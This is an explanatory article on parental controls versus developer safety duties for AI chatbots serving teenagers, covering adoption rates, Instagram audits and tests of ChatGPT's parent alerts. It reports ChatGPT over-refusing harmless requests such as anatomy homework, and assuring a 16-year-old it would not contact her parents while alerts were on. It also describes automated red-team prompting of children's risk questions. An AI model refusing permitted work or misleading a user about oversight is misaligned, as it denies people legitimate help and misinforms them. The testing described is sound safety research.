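# Safety settings for users and parents versus safety duties for AI developers

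## What are user-side controls and developer duties, and why are they set against each other?

Companies that run AI chatbots can protect young users by changing how the system behaves or by giving families settings to manage, such as parental controls, alerts, time limits and privacy switches. Companies, parents, child-safety groups, legislators and courts disagree about how much protection should come from each approach.

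Take a fifteen-year-old who tells a chatbot late one evening that she does not want to be alive. The model might recognise what she means, respond to the feeling, refuse to discuss methods and give her a crisis line. Her account might carry a stricter content filter that was on from the day she opened it. The company might alert her father, if the two of them had joined their accounts at some earlier point. Or she might find the chatbot closed, because he set it to shut at ten. (It is not obvious that this last one helps her. A closed chatbot gives no bad answers, but it gives no crisis line either.)

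### From "the user must act" to "nobody needs to act"

The father's ten o'clock rule is a user-side control, a setting or tool that a user or guardian must find, switch on or manage to get any protection from it. The model's answer falls under a developer duty, an obligation on the company that builds or runs a system to make it safe whatever the user does. Such a duty may come from a statute, a settlement, the company's own promises or ordinary morality.

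Many measures fall between user-side controls and developer duties. A default is the setting a company chooses, which applies unless someone changes it. A parent-locked default is a protection that starts on and that only a parent can loosen. Some protections work only through a linked account, which is a child's account that the family has connected to a parent's so the parent can change settings or receive alerts. A parent alert is a message the company sends to the linked parent when it detects signs of serious risk.

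OpenAI's ChatGPT has examples all along this scale. The table is based on two OpenAI help pages, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* and *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*, as they stood in late 2026.

| Protection | What the family must do first | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable | Link accounts, find the setting, choose the hours | The parent; the teenager too, by unlinking |
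| Parent alerts | Link accounts (alerts then start on) | Either of them, by unlinking |
| Filter on sensitive content | Nothing | A linked parent, in some cases |
| The model's other protections for teenagers | Nothing | Nobody in the family |

A teenager cannot change what a linked parent has set, but she can end the link at any time. OpenAI then notifies the parent, and the quiet hours and alerts stop. The filter does not depend on the link. If anything, the link weakens the filter, because it lets a parent turn it off when nobody at home could otherwise do so.

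The two lower rows do depend on OpenAI knowing that the user is a teenager, which is a problem of its own.

### What the chatbots now offer

OpenAI launched parental controls on 29 September 2025. As described in OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), a parent or teenager invites the other to link accounts. Once the other accepts, the parent can set quiet hours or switch off voice, memory, image generation and the use of the teenager's chats to train models. Linking also turns on a filter that reduces graphic material, viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, and extreme beauty ideals. OpenAI said then that, until it could predict users' ages, parental controls would be the most effective way for parents to get their teenagers into the age-appropriate version.

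That method of predicting age began to roll out on 20 January 2026. It is a form of age assurance, which means any method of establishing a user's age. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active, patterns of use and the age its holder gave. If the estimate is under 18, much the same filter switches on without a parent doing anything, and it also covers depictions of self-harm. Where OpenAI is unsure, it applies the safer version. So in less than four months, one protection moved most of the way from the "user must act" end of the scale to the other. The filter had needed a parent only because OpenAI had no estimate of the user's age.

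On 18 August 2026 the company packaged all this as ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promises safeguards on self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and explicit content, as well as reminders to take breaks and cues that ChatGPT is an AI. For under-18s, the model should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Teenagers do not need to turn the package on, and OpenAI's current help page, *ChatGPT for Teens*, says linking a parent is optional.

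The default settings for a teenager's linked ChatGPT account are less uniformly protective than "on by default" might suggest. OpenAI lists eleven settings. One, the content filter, is a protection that starts on. Quiet hours, study mode (in which ChatGPT guides a student towards an answer instead of supplying it) and scheduled study hours would restrict or redirect the teenager's use, but all three start off. The other seven are features or permissions that start on, at least where they are available: model training, memory, a health feature, voice, image generation, and two that let OpenAI's work agent reach the internet. A parent who wants the more cautious arrangement has to turn those seven off.

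Parents receive alerts only if their account is linked to their teenager's. Trained reviewers check signs of serious self-harm or disordered eating before OpenAI sends an alert. A company executive told the technology site Engadget that OpenAI aims to reach the parent within an hour of the teenager's prompt. An update dated 13 July 2026 in *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish edition of OpenAI's launch post, added alerts for linked teenagers whose accounts OpenAI bans for violent activity. The parent gets a short description of the concern but never the conversation. OpenAI warns that the system may miss some cases.

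The automatic settings all depend on the age estimate, which OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* acknowledges is imperfect. An adult mistakenly placed in the teen version can get out by giving a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside verification company. A fifteen-year-old whom the system mistakes for an adult has no particular reason to report the error.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has also come to combine parental controls with its own restrictions, though less directly. *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025) announced that parents would be able to switch off their teenagers' one-on-one chats with AI characters, which are chatbots with invented personalities, or block particular characters. Parents would not be able to turn off Meta's general AI assistant (Fortune, 2025). In January 2026, before the switch had arrived, Meta said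 it would suspend teenagers' access to the existing characters everywhere while it built a new version, so families would not have to manage that risk for the time being. The suspension also covered users who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's age prediction classified as teenagers.

For the assistant, Meta kept the settings and added to them:

- Since April 2026 parents who use its supervision tools can see the topics a teenager raised over the past seven days, as Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) explains. A parent can learn that mental health came up, but not what the teenager wrote.
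- In July 2026 came alerts about suicide and self-harm, first in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) says that people review every flagged chat first and that Meta will alert the parent if the teenager's intent is ambiguous.
- Teenagers start on a content setting modelled on films for ages 13 and up. Parents can opt for a stricter one, under which the assistant declines more prompts.
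- On 5 October 2026 Meta began extending supervision to its separate Meta AI app, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*.

In April 2025, Google told parents that children under 13 with supervised accounts would soon be able to use its chatbot, Gemini. According to Google's support page, a parent must now enable Gemini first and gets an email when the child first activates it. ChatGPT, by contrast, is available to teenagers with default protections even if their parents do nothing. Google's launch email, quoted in 9to5Google's *Gemini app coming soon to kids, parents can manage with Family Link* (2025), also asked parents to remind their child that Gemini is not human. ChatGPT for Teens builds this reminder into the product. Google's *AI Literacy Hub and Digital Well-being* describes the company's own automatic evaluations and additional training,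 which are meant to keep young people from forming unhealthy attachments to its AI.

Character.AI, a service built around companion characters, went furthest by closing open-ended chat to under-18s in November 2025. It had offered parents a weekly email about their teenager's activity since March of that year.

### Two senses of responsibility

People on every side of this dispute say that safety is a "shared responsibility". The phrase can mean that several parties should act to prevent harm, or that several parties should answer for harm after it happens, whether by explaining, paying or changing something. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI says "it's on us" to make ChatGPT suit teenagers. The company is accepting responsibility in the first sense, but this doesn't settle who answers for the harm if the work is done badly.

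A setting can divide the responsibility for preventing harm without changing who should answer for harm that occurs. Suppose a mother takes on part of the work of prevention by linking her account to her son's and setting quiet hours from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. At 5 p.m., the chatbot talks him through a dangerous fasting plan. Quiet hours did not cover that time, and she could not read the conversation or change how the model answers questions about food. The fact that she set quiet hours does not affect who should answer for the fasting plan.

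If she had turned off the content filter and that had let the plan through, her choice would have contributed to the harm, and it would be strange to ignore it. The company would still have to explain why the teenager's other protections didn't stop the plan, since OpenAI says those stay in place when the filter is off.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a parent never linked an account. The parent is not responsible for the harm that followed just because the company offered a setting and the parent did not use it. The parent must also have known about the setting, or been at fault for not knowing, and have been able to use it, and the setting must have been one that would have prevented the harm. Any of these conditions may not be met, and lawyers now argue over them in court. If an unused setting were enough to make the parent responsible, a company could reduce its own responsibility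 simply by adding settings.

### Why the two are set against each other

User-side controls and developer duties are compatible. A parent alert, for example, works only if the company can detect distress and the parent can respond to it. The two are set against each other because a control can be used as a substitute for a duty. When someone asks why a product was not safer to begin with, the company can point to the setting it offers.

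One argument for user-side controls is that families differ. Parents disagree about bedtimes, homework help, and how much romance or violence a fourteen-year-old should read in fiction. A company that sets one rule for all of them overrides people who know the child and have authority over her upbringing. Google's *New digital protections for kids, teens and parents* says "What's right for every family is different", and OpenAI gave much the same reason for making its settings optional. A badly chosen uniform rule also restricts adults whom the system mistakes for children and older teenagers who could have handled what it blocks. Some people outside the companies also see value in the controls. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that OpenAI consulted, called the 2025 controls a good starting point, though he said they work best alongside family rules and continuing conversation.

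Critics reply that controls leave safety to the people with the least knowledge and power. The company can study its model's behavior across a vast number of conversations and retrain it, while a parent sees a page of toggles and, at most, a list of topics. Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* reports that child-safety experts think the default restrictions of ChatGPT for Teens do not go far enough, and that many of its most important features require a linked parent, who may have trouble finding them. This also raises a concern about fairness, because teenagers whose parents are absent, overworked or the cause of their distress are the least likely to have a linked account and may need the protection most.

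Each side's argument is strong for some protections and weak for others. OpenAI cannot know when a household goes to bed, and it cannot alert a parent until someone identifies that parent, so quiet hours and parent alerts more or less have to be at least partly user-side controls. Meta is building a way to contact the emergency services about users at imminent risk, including adults, which would not depend on having a parent to alert. The argument for family choice is much weaker for a filter on self-harm content, because hardly any family wants its child to have such material and the company needs nothing from parents to block it.

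ChatGPT can use what it has saved about a teenager to personalise its replies, and in most places this memory feature is on by default. Josh Golin, who directs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told Engadget that memory is among the features that most drive attachment, because a chatbot that remembers less about a user is less likely to form a relationship with them. Other families may find memory useful for schoolwork, and they may be right. But respecting their choice does not settle whether it should be on by default. OpenAI could turn it off by default for teenagers, and families who wanted it could then turn it on with about as many taps as worried families now need to turn it off.

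## How many parents and users switch safety settings on?

A safety setting that is off by default helps only the families who turn it on. Its adoption rate is the share of eligible people for whom it is on. Companies have released few counts of how many people use tools that link a parent's account to a teenager's, and the counts they have released are very small.

### The companies' own counts

The earliest figure is for Instagram, where fewer than 10% of teenagers had parental supervision on by the end of 2022, the Washington Post reported in January 2024. According to Social Media Today, the Post relied on anonymous sources, and Michigan Public (2024) attributed the figure to Meta's internal research. Both the parent and the teenager had to opt in, so either could lower the figure by not doing so.

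Two other companies gave figures early in 2024, after US senators asked for them following a hearing on child sexual exploitation. Snap, which owns Snapchat, reported that about 400,000 teenagers had linked their accounts to about 200,000 parents (*Questions for the Record for Mr. Evan Spiegel*, 2024). That was roughly 0.7% of the 60 million or so users aged 13 to 17 that Snapchat averaged daily worldwide in 2023. The chat service Discord, which had offered its tool for linking accounts only since the previous summer, counted 15,500 linked under-18s and 15,000 parents on 2 February 2024 (*Questions for the Record*, 2024). *Fewer than 1% of parents use social media tools* (Tenbarge, 2024), a report for NBC News, compared Discord's count with its roughly 2.7 million monthly US users under 18, which gives about 0.6%. Discord did not say whether all the linked teenagers were American, so the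 US rate may be lower.

These rates move a good deal with the denominator. Snap's chief executive told the senators that 400,000 out of 20 million teenagers had linked accounts, which Science News Explores' *U.S. lawmakers look for ways to protect kids on social media* gives as 2%. That is three times the rate one gets from Snap's written answers, with the same 400,000 on top. (The 20 million are probably American users, in which case 2% is too high for the United States unless every linked teenager lives there.)

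Meta (2024) was also asked how many people used its supervision tools, but it answered with a retention rate. It said that over 90% of the American parents and teenagers who take up supervision still have it 30 days later. That could be true at any adoption rate. If ten families in a million switched supervision on and nine kept it, the retention rate would be 90%.

Newer figures came out in August 2026, at a trial in Oakland, California, where four states accused Meta of misleading the public about the risks its platforms pose to young people. The figures cover tools that teenagers set for themselves, not parental supervision. Take a Break, which Instagram launched in 2021, suggests a pause after a set time. Quiet Mode, from 2023, silences notifications at night. Adoption was 1.8% for Take a Break and 8.7% for Quiet Mode, according to internal documents cited in SBS's *Meta touted its teen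 safety tool*. The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default* reports that George Volichenko, a former Meta data scientist, told the jury that fewer than 0.165% of teenage users had switched on Take a Break and then taken the break. Meta's lawyer replied that this still came to hundreds of thousands of teenagers, and Volichenko agreed.

Meta had also published a retention rate for this tool. In December 2021 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. In court he confirmed that Meta had never disclosed how few had set them, according to Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). He could not recall whether Meta had ever disclosed the share of teen accounts with parental controls on. The Post's figure for 2022 therefore seems to be the latest available for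 Instagram supervision.

### Why survey figures are so much higher

The Family Online Safety Institute, a nonprofit, surveyed American families in 2025 with the polling company Ipsos. The California State Assembly's *Online Safety Controls* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, reports that 47% of parents use screen-time controls on smartphones, 46% use controls on desktop computers and 35% use them on game consoles. Fortune (2025) describes the 47% as parents who make full use of the controls they have, which is a different claim. The article also lists the seven kinds of control the institute studied, including web filters, time limits and spending caps. The institute's head, Stephen Balkam, called these levels of adoption low.

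Most of the gap between 47% and less than 1% arises because pollsters and companies count different things. Suppose a mother limits her son's phone to two hours a day but has never opened the parental settings of any app on it. She would truthfully tell a pollster that she uses parental controls, while Snap and Discord would correctly count her son as unlinked. A parent can set up a phone-level control once to cover every app on the phone, but has to set up app-level controls separately for each app.

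Surveys also often include parents of small children, while the company counts above cover only teenagers. *Who Is Ultimately Responsible for Children's Internet Safety?* (Howell, 2024), a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, cites a 2023 survey of Apple users in which 51% used app controls overall, but 86% did so for children under five. Use fell rapidly as children reached adolescence. So even if about half of all parents use controls, the share among parents of fifteen-year-olds can be much lower.

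Some of the gap is probably over-reporting. For its *Aura Parental Controls Survey* (2023), Ipsos asked about particular kinds of app, so the results come closer to what the companies count. It interviewed 684 parents of under-18s in August 2023 for Aura, a company that sells parental controls. In the table, the middle column covers all the parents whose children used such services, and the right-hand column covers only those whose children used that kind of app.

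| Kind of app | Parents who believe it has parental controls | Parents of its users who say they use them |
|---|---|---|
| Video streaming | 70% | 50% |
| Photo and video sharing (Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok) | 43% | 29% |
| Gaming | 40% | 36% |
| Microblogging (Twitter, Threads) | 18% | 23% |
| Interest-based chat (Reddit, Discord) | 18% | 19% |

Among parents whose children used microblogging apps, 23% said they used the parental controls there, yet Twitter, now X, had none in early 2024, as Tenbarge noted. Only 107 parents answered about microblogging apps, and some may have meant Threads. But a fair number seem to have been thinking of controls on the phone or a privacy setting, or giving the answer a careful parent would give. The same may be true of chat apps, where the figure was 19%, about thirty times Discord's own rate half a year later.

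Both kinds of number are valid, but for different purposes. Surveys give a rough idea of how many parents do something technical about their children's devices, but only a company's own count shows how many parents it could reach through a linked account.

### What is known about chatbots

Figures for how many parents and users switch on safety settings in AI chatbots are hard to find, if anyone has published them. The share of teenage ChatGPT, Gemini or Meta AI accounts linked to a parent would be the obvious starting point for judging the companies' parental tools. Some of these tools are very new, but ChatGPT's have been available for more than a year.

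The missing figure matters most for parent alerts, because they go only to parents who have linked accounts with their teenagers. At Snapchat's adoption rate of 0.7%, alerts could reach the parents of about 7 in every 1,000 distressed teenagers, assuming distress is equally common among linked and unlinked teenagers. At Instagram's "under 10%", they could reach the parents of fewer than 100 in every 1,000. ChatGPT's rate might be well above either, since the launch drew a lot of attention. Without the figure, outsiders cannot tell whether the alerts cover enough teenagers to work as a safety system or only as many as a small pilot would.

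A parent has to enable Gemini for a child under 13, so the opt-in rate is 100% by definition. That figure leaves out any child who uses an ordinary account with a false age.

There is better evidence on an earlier step, whether parents know their teenagers use chatbots. *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 American teenagers and their parents, conducted between 25 September and 9 October 2025. It found that 64% of the teenagers said they used chatbots, but only 51% of the parents said their teenager did. Another 18% of parents said their teenager did not, and about three in ten were not sure.

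It is tempting to read the 13-point difference as 13% of parents being wrong, but one can get something more useful out of it. Even if every parent who answered yes was right, those parents account for at most 51 of the 64 teenagers per hundred who use chatbots. At least a fifth of teenage users, then, have a parent who either believes they don't use chatbots or isn't sure. Those parents have little reason to go looking for a linking page. (OpenAI launched its controls on the fifth day of the survey, so the answers cannot show any effect of them.)

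### Why families leave the controls off

In the Ipsos survey, 381 parents had left the controls off on at least one kind of service. When asked why, 60% said they trusted their children to make good decisions, 29% had not known the controls existed, 13% thought the controls did not work, 9% found them difficult to set up and 8% trusted the services to be safe. Parents could give more than one reason.

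The 29% probably understates how unaware parents are. When Ipsos asked all the parents whether photo and video sharing apps had parental controls, 37% did not know and another 20% wrongly said they had none. For interest-based chat apps, 59% did not know. The table above also loosely fits an awareness problem, since parents use controls most on streaming services, where they are most likely to have heard of them. Streaming is also where the fewest parents are worried, so worry is unlikely to explain the pattern. Snap told the Senate that it had studied how aware parents were of its tool, but its answer did not include the results.

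The evidence that lack of time keeps parents from using the settings is weaker, partly because Ipsos did not offer it as an answer. The case rests on how much work the settings take. The California State Assembly paper cites research by the University of Michigan and Common Sense Media which found that teenagers use an average of 40 apps, and it quotes the psychologist Jean Twenge, who called setting up the controls on a Mac "a day-long exercise in frustration." The settings do not carry over from one app to the next. A stranger can meet a child in a game, continue on Discord and finish in Instagram messages, so a parent who wants to monitor all of these contacts has to set up three systems. Meta told the senators that supervising many apps is hard for parents, and gave this as a reason for a federal law that would make app stores ask for parental approval. Such a law would move a good part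 of the work to the companies that run those stores.

Reviewers quoted in the Assembly paper describe the parental settings in most social media apps as "buried or hard to use." Only 9% of parents complained about difficult setup, but this is weak evidence against the reviewers' description, because parents who never found the settings could not say whether they were confusing. Volichenko testified that Quiet Mode was hard to find within Instagram and that this reduced its adoption. The 13% who doubted that the controls work are a smaller group, and Ipsos did not ask why they doubted it. Some may have seen a child get around a control, while others may only have assumed that children can.

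Linking accounts also depends on the teenager, who has to accept the link on ChatGPT and had to opt in on Instagram, so some accounts will be unlinked because the teenager refused. None of the reasons in the Ipsos survey covers a parent who asked and was refused.

Companies also affect how many people use a safety setting when they choose whether it is on by default. Ortutay (2026), in *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature*, reports Volichenko's testimony that his team wanted Take a Break on by default for younger teenagers, because far more people use a feature that starts on than one they have to turn on. Management refused. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," he said, referring to how long and how often people used the product. Arturo Bejar, a former Meta engineering director, compared the tool to an airbag that the driver has to switch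 on at the start of every trip.

Meta made Take a Break a default for all teen accounts in late 2024, a year after the states sued, and Mosseri told the court that this made the early numbers moot. They no longer describe Instagram, but they are still very good evidence of what happens when a company leaves a safety tool off and waits for people to find it.

### Which families switch them on

Few studies break adoption down by income or education. The Assembly paper, citing Zhao, Bazarova and Valle (2023), says that differences in economic, social and cultural resources affect adoption, so parents with more of these resources are better placed to use the most effective strategies. This claim does not include an estimate of how large the effect is.

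The Pew survey measured the income gap in talking about chatbots, not in using safety settings. In higher-income households, 56% of parents had talked with their teenager about chatbots, compared with 43% in households earning less than $30,000 a year. Most parents worry about teenagers getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot, but three in ten lower-income parents were comfortable with it, compared with 18% of parents overall. If lower-income parents are also less likely to link accounts with their teenager, parent alerts will be less common in the homes where parents are more relaxed about a teenager confiding in a chatbot. This inference is tentative, because talking doesn't require an account or a settings menu, and the gap for linking could be wider or even run the other way.

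The make-up of the adopting group matters because an adoption rate counts families, while what one wants to know is how many of the teenagers heading for trouble are in those families. The two are related simply:

share of at-risk teenagers covered = adoption rate × (risk among adopters ÷ average risk)

Suppose that out of 1,000 teenagers, 100 have linked accounts and 50 will at some point tell a chatbot that they want to die. If teenagers with linked accounts are as likely to say this as the average teenager, 5 of the 50 have a parent who could get an alert, which matches the 10% adoption rate. If they are only two-fifths as likely, 2 of the 50 do, so the control covers just 4% of the teenagers it is meant for. This selection problem would make every adoption rate above overstate how many of the people who need a control are covered by it.

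Parental controls raise a fairness concern because teenagers with absent, overworked or harmful parents may be less likely to have them. A family that has managed to link accounts is probably on decent terms already.

But selection can also make adopters higher-risk than average, since some parents link accounts because they have already found something frightening. If the 60% who cite trust are right about their children, the families without controls also include many low-risk teenagers, and the adoption rate understates protection. How far to trust their judgment depends on how much parents know. The Assembly paper cites a 2023 Microsoft survey in which 74% of teenagers had met some online risk in the past year, while 62% of parents thought their child had. In both this survey and Pew's, parents underestimated what their children were doing. I think selection makes adoption rates look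 somewhat too good for the most serious risks, but none of these surveys directly measures the risk in adopting families.

### Non-use as a considered choice

Perhaps many parents have thought about the controls and decided against them. The 60% who trust their children seem to have done so, and use falls steeply as children grow up, as one would expect if parents were loosening the rules on purpose. Pew Research Center has also found that the vast majority of parents talk with their teenagers about social media, and a good conversation may do more than parental controls. Some tools also don't suit some children. Questioned by Meta's lawyer, Volichenko agreed that a teenager who opens Instagram many times a day for short periods would never trigger a break reminder.

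This reading fits a parent who has stopped using a web filter for their sixteen-year-old. It is a poor explanation for the 29% who did not know the controls existed, since they could not have made a decision about them.

Parents' worry is also evidence against the view that leaving the controls off is a settled, contented choice. Among parents whose children used photo and video sharing apps, 78% told Ipsos they were very or somewhat concerned about it, and 66% said they did not use the parental controls, so at least 44% were concerned and did not use them. This evidence is limited because most of the concerned parents were only "somewhat" concerned, and a mildly concerned parent can still sensibly decide to leave the controls off.

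Considered choice doesn't explain rates under 1% either. If around half of parents use some control on some device, those parents don't object to controls in general. For Snapchat's rate to reflect their judgement, almost all of them would have had to look at Snapchat's tool and reject it, or decide that the phone's own settings were enough. Some surely did decide the phone's settings were enough, but it seems much more likely that most never looked at Snapchat's tool.

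"I trust my child" is also a weaker reason with a chatbot than with most of what Ipsos asked about. A parent may be right that her daughter makes good decisions, but the daughter can still get a bad answer to a sensible question.

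## Do the controls work as described when they are switched on?

A family that switches on a safety setting relies on the company's description of it. Researchers and child-safety groups have checked some of these descriptions by opening accounts as fictional teenagers and recording what happens. They have found many failures, though they and the companies often disagree about what counts as a failure. A tool may do less than the company promised, or it may work as the help page describes but do less than a parent would expect from its name.

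ChatGPT's study hours work as the help page describes, but their name suggests a stricter control. A parent can choose hours during which new chats start in study mode. The Youth AI Safety Institute, a branch of Common Sense Media, found in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) that a teenager could leave study mode with almost no effort, and that ChatGPT then completed every assignment the testers gave it. According to *Not safe for kids*, an Axios report (Fried, 2026), OpenAI confirmed that it had deliberately let students leave study mode. It had consulted education experts and teenagers and chosen a flexible tool over a lock. Parents would therefore be mistaken to think that setting study hours blocks ready-made homework answers during that time.

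### Instagram's teen safety tools

Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) covers 47 of 53 safety tools for teenagers on Instagram. Arturo Bejar, a former Meta engineering director, tried them from test accounts in March 2025. Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University, then helped him verify the results in June and July. They judged 30 of the 47 tools (64%) ineffective, found that eight (17%) worked as described, and placed the other nine in between. For example, the Irish Examiner's *Instagram's 'woefully ineffective' safety tools still put children at risk* reports that adults could easily message teenagers who did not follow them, although teen accounts are supposed to block this.

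Meta replied that the report misrepresents its work on teen safety (TribLive). It also called the findings "dangerously speculative" and said its features reduce teenagers' exposure to harmful content and unwanted contact (San Antonio Observer).

Both sides could be right. A test account can show that a failure is possible, while Meta's claim is about how often failures happen. If Instagram's block stopped 95 of every 100 messages from strangers, a persistent tester would still get one through, and Meta could still truthfully say that unwanted contact had fallen. Settling the disagreement would require failure rates across real teenagers' accounts, which Meta can measure but outside testers cannot.

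The 64% also needs some care. Bejar described the tools as mostly "ineffective, unmaintained, quietly changed, or removed", and a tool that Meta has withdrawn is a broken promise but not a malfunction. Each tool counts once, too, so a minor reminder has the same weight as the block on messages from strangers. And the groups behind the report were campaigning for stricter laws, which they called for alongside the findings. Still, a further audit points the same way. According to NYU Tandon's *Many Child Safety Features on Social Apps Don't Work, Report Finds*, researchers at New York University found 51 of 86 features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube "broken, buried, or missing". (A buried feature may work perfectly well for the few who find it.)

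### Which risks set off a parent alert on ChatGPT

Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin tested ChatGPT's parental controls in two phases (Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, January 2026).

The researchers first built a collection of prompts. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote opening questions in children's voices for seven kinds of risk and several age bands. A program sent each question to OpenAI's model, scored the reply, reworded the question and tried again. It stopped when another model judged a reply inappropriate, or after 15 rewordings had failed.

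In the second phase, people typed slightly changed versions of these prompts into the ordinary ChatGPT website from a child's account with parental controls on. The researchers had linked that account to a parent's and watched the parent's inbox for alerts. They used each alert's time and content to match it to a conversation.

Alerts arrived for three of the seven categories. Physical harm produced the most, while pornography and health questions produced them occasionally. In one session, a question about making a large firecracker led to an alert after four minutes, and in another, a question about antidepressants led to one after twelve. Privacy violations (such as finding out where someone lives), fraud, hate speech and malware never produced an alert.

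At that point OpenAI had promised alerts only for signs of self-harm, so the lack of alerts about fraud or malware was not a malfunction. If anything, the firecracker alert went beyond the promise. But parents could easily misread an empty inbox as evidence that their daughter has not asked for a classmate's address or for help with a scam.

The researchers also ran the prompts on two older models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Both sometimes gave mildly sexual material or unsafe fragments of health advice, which the then-current model mostly refused to give. Its remaining lapses were in health and borderline sexual content. Changes to the model therefore improved the responses children received without parents having to set anything, but the four categories without alerts still had none.

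The current model also refused harmless questions, including ones about anatomy homework, historical analysis that quoted slurs, and how to avoid getting hacked. Parents did not hear about those refusals either, so they had no way to know that the controls might be too strict.

The study's design limits its conclusions. No child wrote the prompts, and no specialist in child development checked them. One OpenAI model judged another's replies, so the two may share blind spots, although people reviewed every reply the judge flagged and a tenth of those it cleared. The researchers could not see inside the alert system, so they could not tell whether a missing alert was due to a policy, a threshold or an email problem. The paper's introduction describes a comparison with parental controls on and off, but the results cover only the account with them on, so they cannot show how much the controls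 added to what the model would have refused anyway.

### Silence on new accounts

Common Sense Media's institute tested ChatGPT from July to September 2026, partly to see what it takes to trigger an alert. The institute ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens and half after.

For one test it opened more than a dozen free accounts and linked each to a parent's account before any conversation began. The testers played four invented teenagers, aged 13 to 17. One was suicidal, one was harming herself and two had eating disorders. Conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. The teenagers described their distress explicitly within the first few exchanges, but none of the conversations triggered an alert.

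Four alerts did come during the institute's longer testing, in which it put hundreds of prompts about mental health to two linked accounts registered to 13-year-olds:

| | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that psychiatrists had judged to need a crisis resource | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | 3 hours and 3 days after the first crisis-level message | Within the hour |

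The headline of Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) overemphasizes the ratio of alerts to prompts. A parent needs one alert in time, not 251. The three-day delay is much more worrying, as is the fact that neither of the later alerts showed when the conversation had happened. OpenAI did not repeat those alerts as the crisis conversations went on.

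The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's accumulated history, not on how serious a message is. OpenAI, however, told the Associated Press that most of the testing may have finished before the controls were active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). It said alerts can take about three hours to become active after a parent and teenager link their accounts, because it first checks the adult's identity to avoid connecting a child to the wrong person. The institute checked and found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and it stood by its interpretation.

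The strength of this evidence depends on how many accounts were in the older group, which the institute did not report. If no alerts were sent for ten accounts that had them switched on, the result would be damning, but with only two or three accounts it would be a bad sign but weak evidence.

The theory about account history has other problems. The accounts that produced alerts were paid and those that produced none were free, so they differed in more than history. One alert also dates from 28 August, three days after the second round of testing began, which is hard to reconcile with "weeks" of history unless testers had used that account before. Running the same conversations on new accounts that had been linked for only a day would do much to settle the question.

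The delay matters to families even if OpenAI is right about the cause, because some parents will link accounts on the day something frightens them. OpenAI mentioned the delay on its help page only after the institute's test, so until then parents would have had no reason to think the alerts were not yet working. Parents had a similar problem with alerts about eating disorders, which OpenAI announced on 18 August but did not start until 10 September.

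The linking delay does not explain everything the testers saw. On one linked account, ChatGPT assured a 16-year-old that it would not contact her parents, although alerts were on. When the institute tested mental health apps built for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes.

The institute discloses that it receives industry funding, including from companies whose products it tests, and the Associated Press reports that OpenAI is one of the funders. The institute says it has full editorial independence, and it gave OpenAI a draft to check for factual errors. Money from OpenAI would be a reason to go easy on ChatGPT, but the institute gave it the worst of five ratings. An advocacy group may also have reasons to look for faults, so it is unfortunate that the number of accounts is missing.

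### Why alerts are hard to get right

Both the software that flags a conversation and the people who then review it can raise a false alarm about a teenager who is safe or miss one who isn't. When OpenAI introduced the alerts in 2025, it accepted that some would be false and said this was better than staying silent.

The difficulty is that acute danger is rare, so even a good detector will flag many more safe teenagers than endangered ones. Here is an example with invented numbers. Take 100,000 teenagers with linked accounts, of whom 100 are in acute danger in a given week. The detector catches 90% of those 100, and it wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. It finds 90 of the teenagers in danger, but 1% of the other 99,900 is 999 false alarms. Only about 8% of its flags are real:

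share of flags that are real = (0.001 × 0.90) ÷ (0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.08

The detector performs badly here only because so few of the teenagers it monitors are in danger. In a clinic where one teenager in ten was in danger, 91% of its flags would be correct.

A company can cut the false alarms by having people check the flags or by making the detector stricter. Suppose reviewers dismiss 90% of the false alarms but also, by mistake, 10% of the real cases. Suppose a stricter detector flags only 0.1% of safe teenagers but catches 60% of those in danger. (These numbers are invented as well.)

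| | Original detector | Original detector plus human review | Stricter detector, no review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers in danger whose parents get an alert | 90 of 100 | 81 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| False alarms | 999 | about 100 | about 100 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 8% | 45% | 38% |

Human review does better than the stricter detector in this example, but reviewers have to look at about a thousand private conversations a week from teenagers who are not in danger. Their review also uses up part of the hour within which OpenAI aims to reach the parent. With ten million linked teenagers instead of 100,000, they would have to review about 109,000 flags a week.

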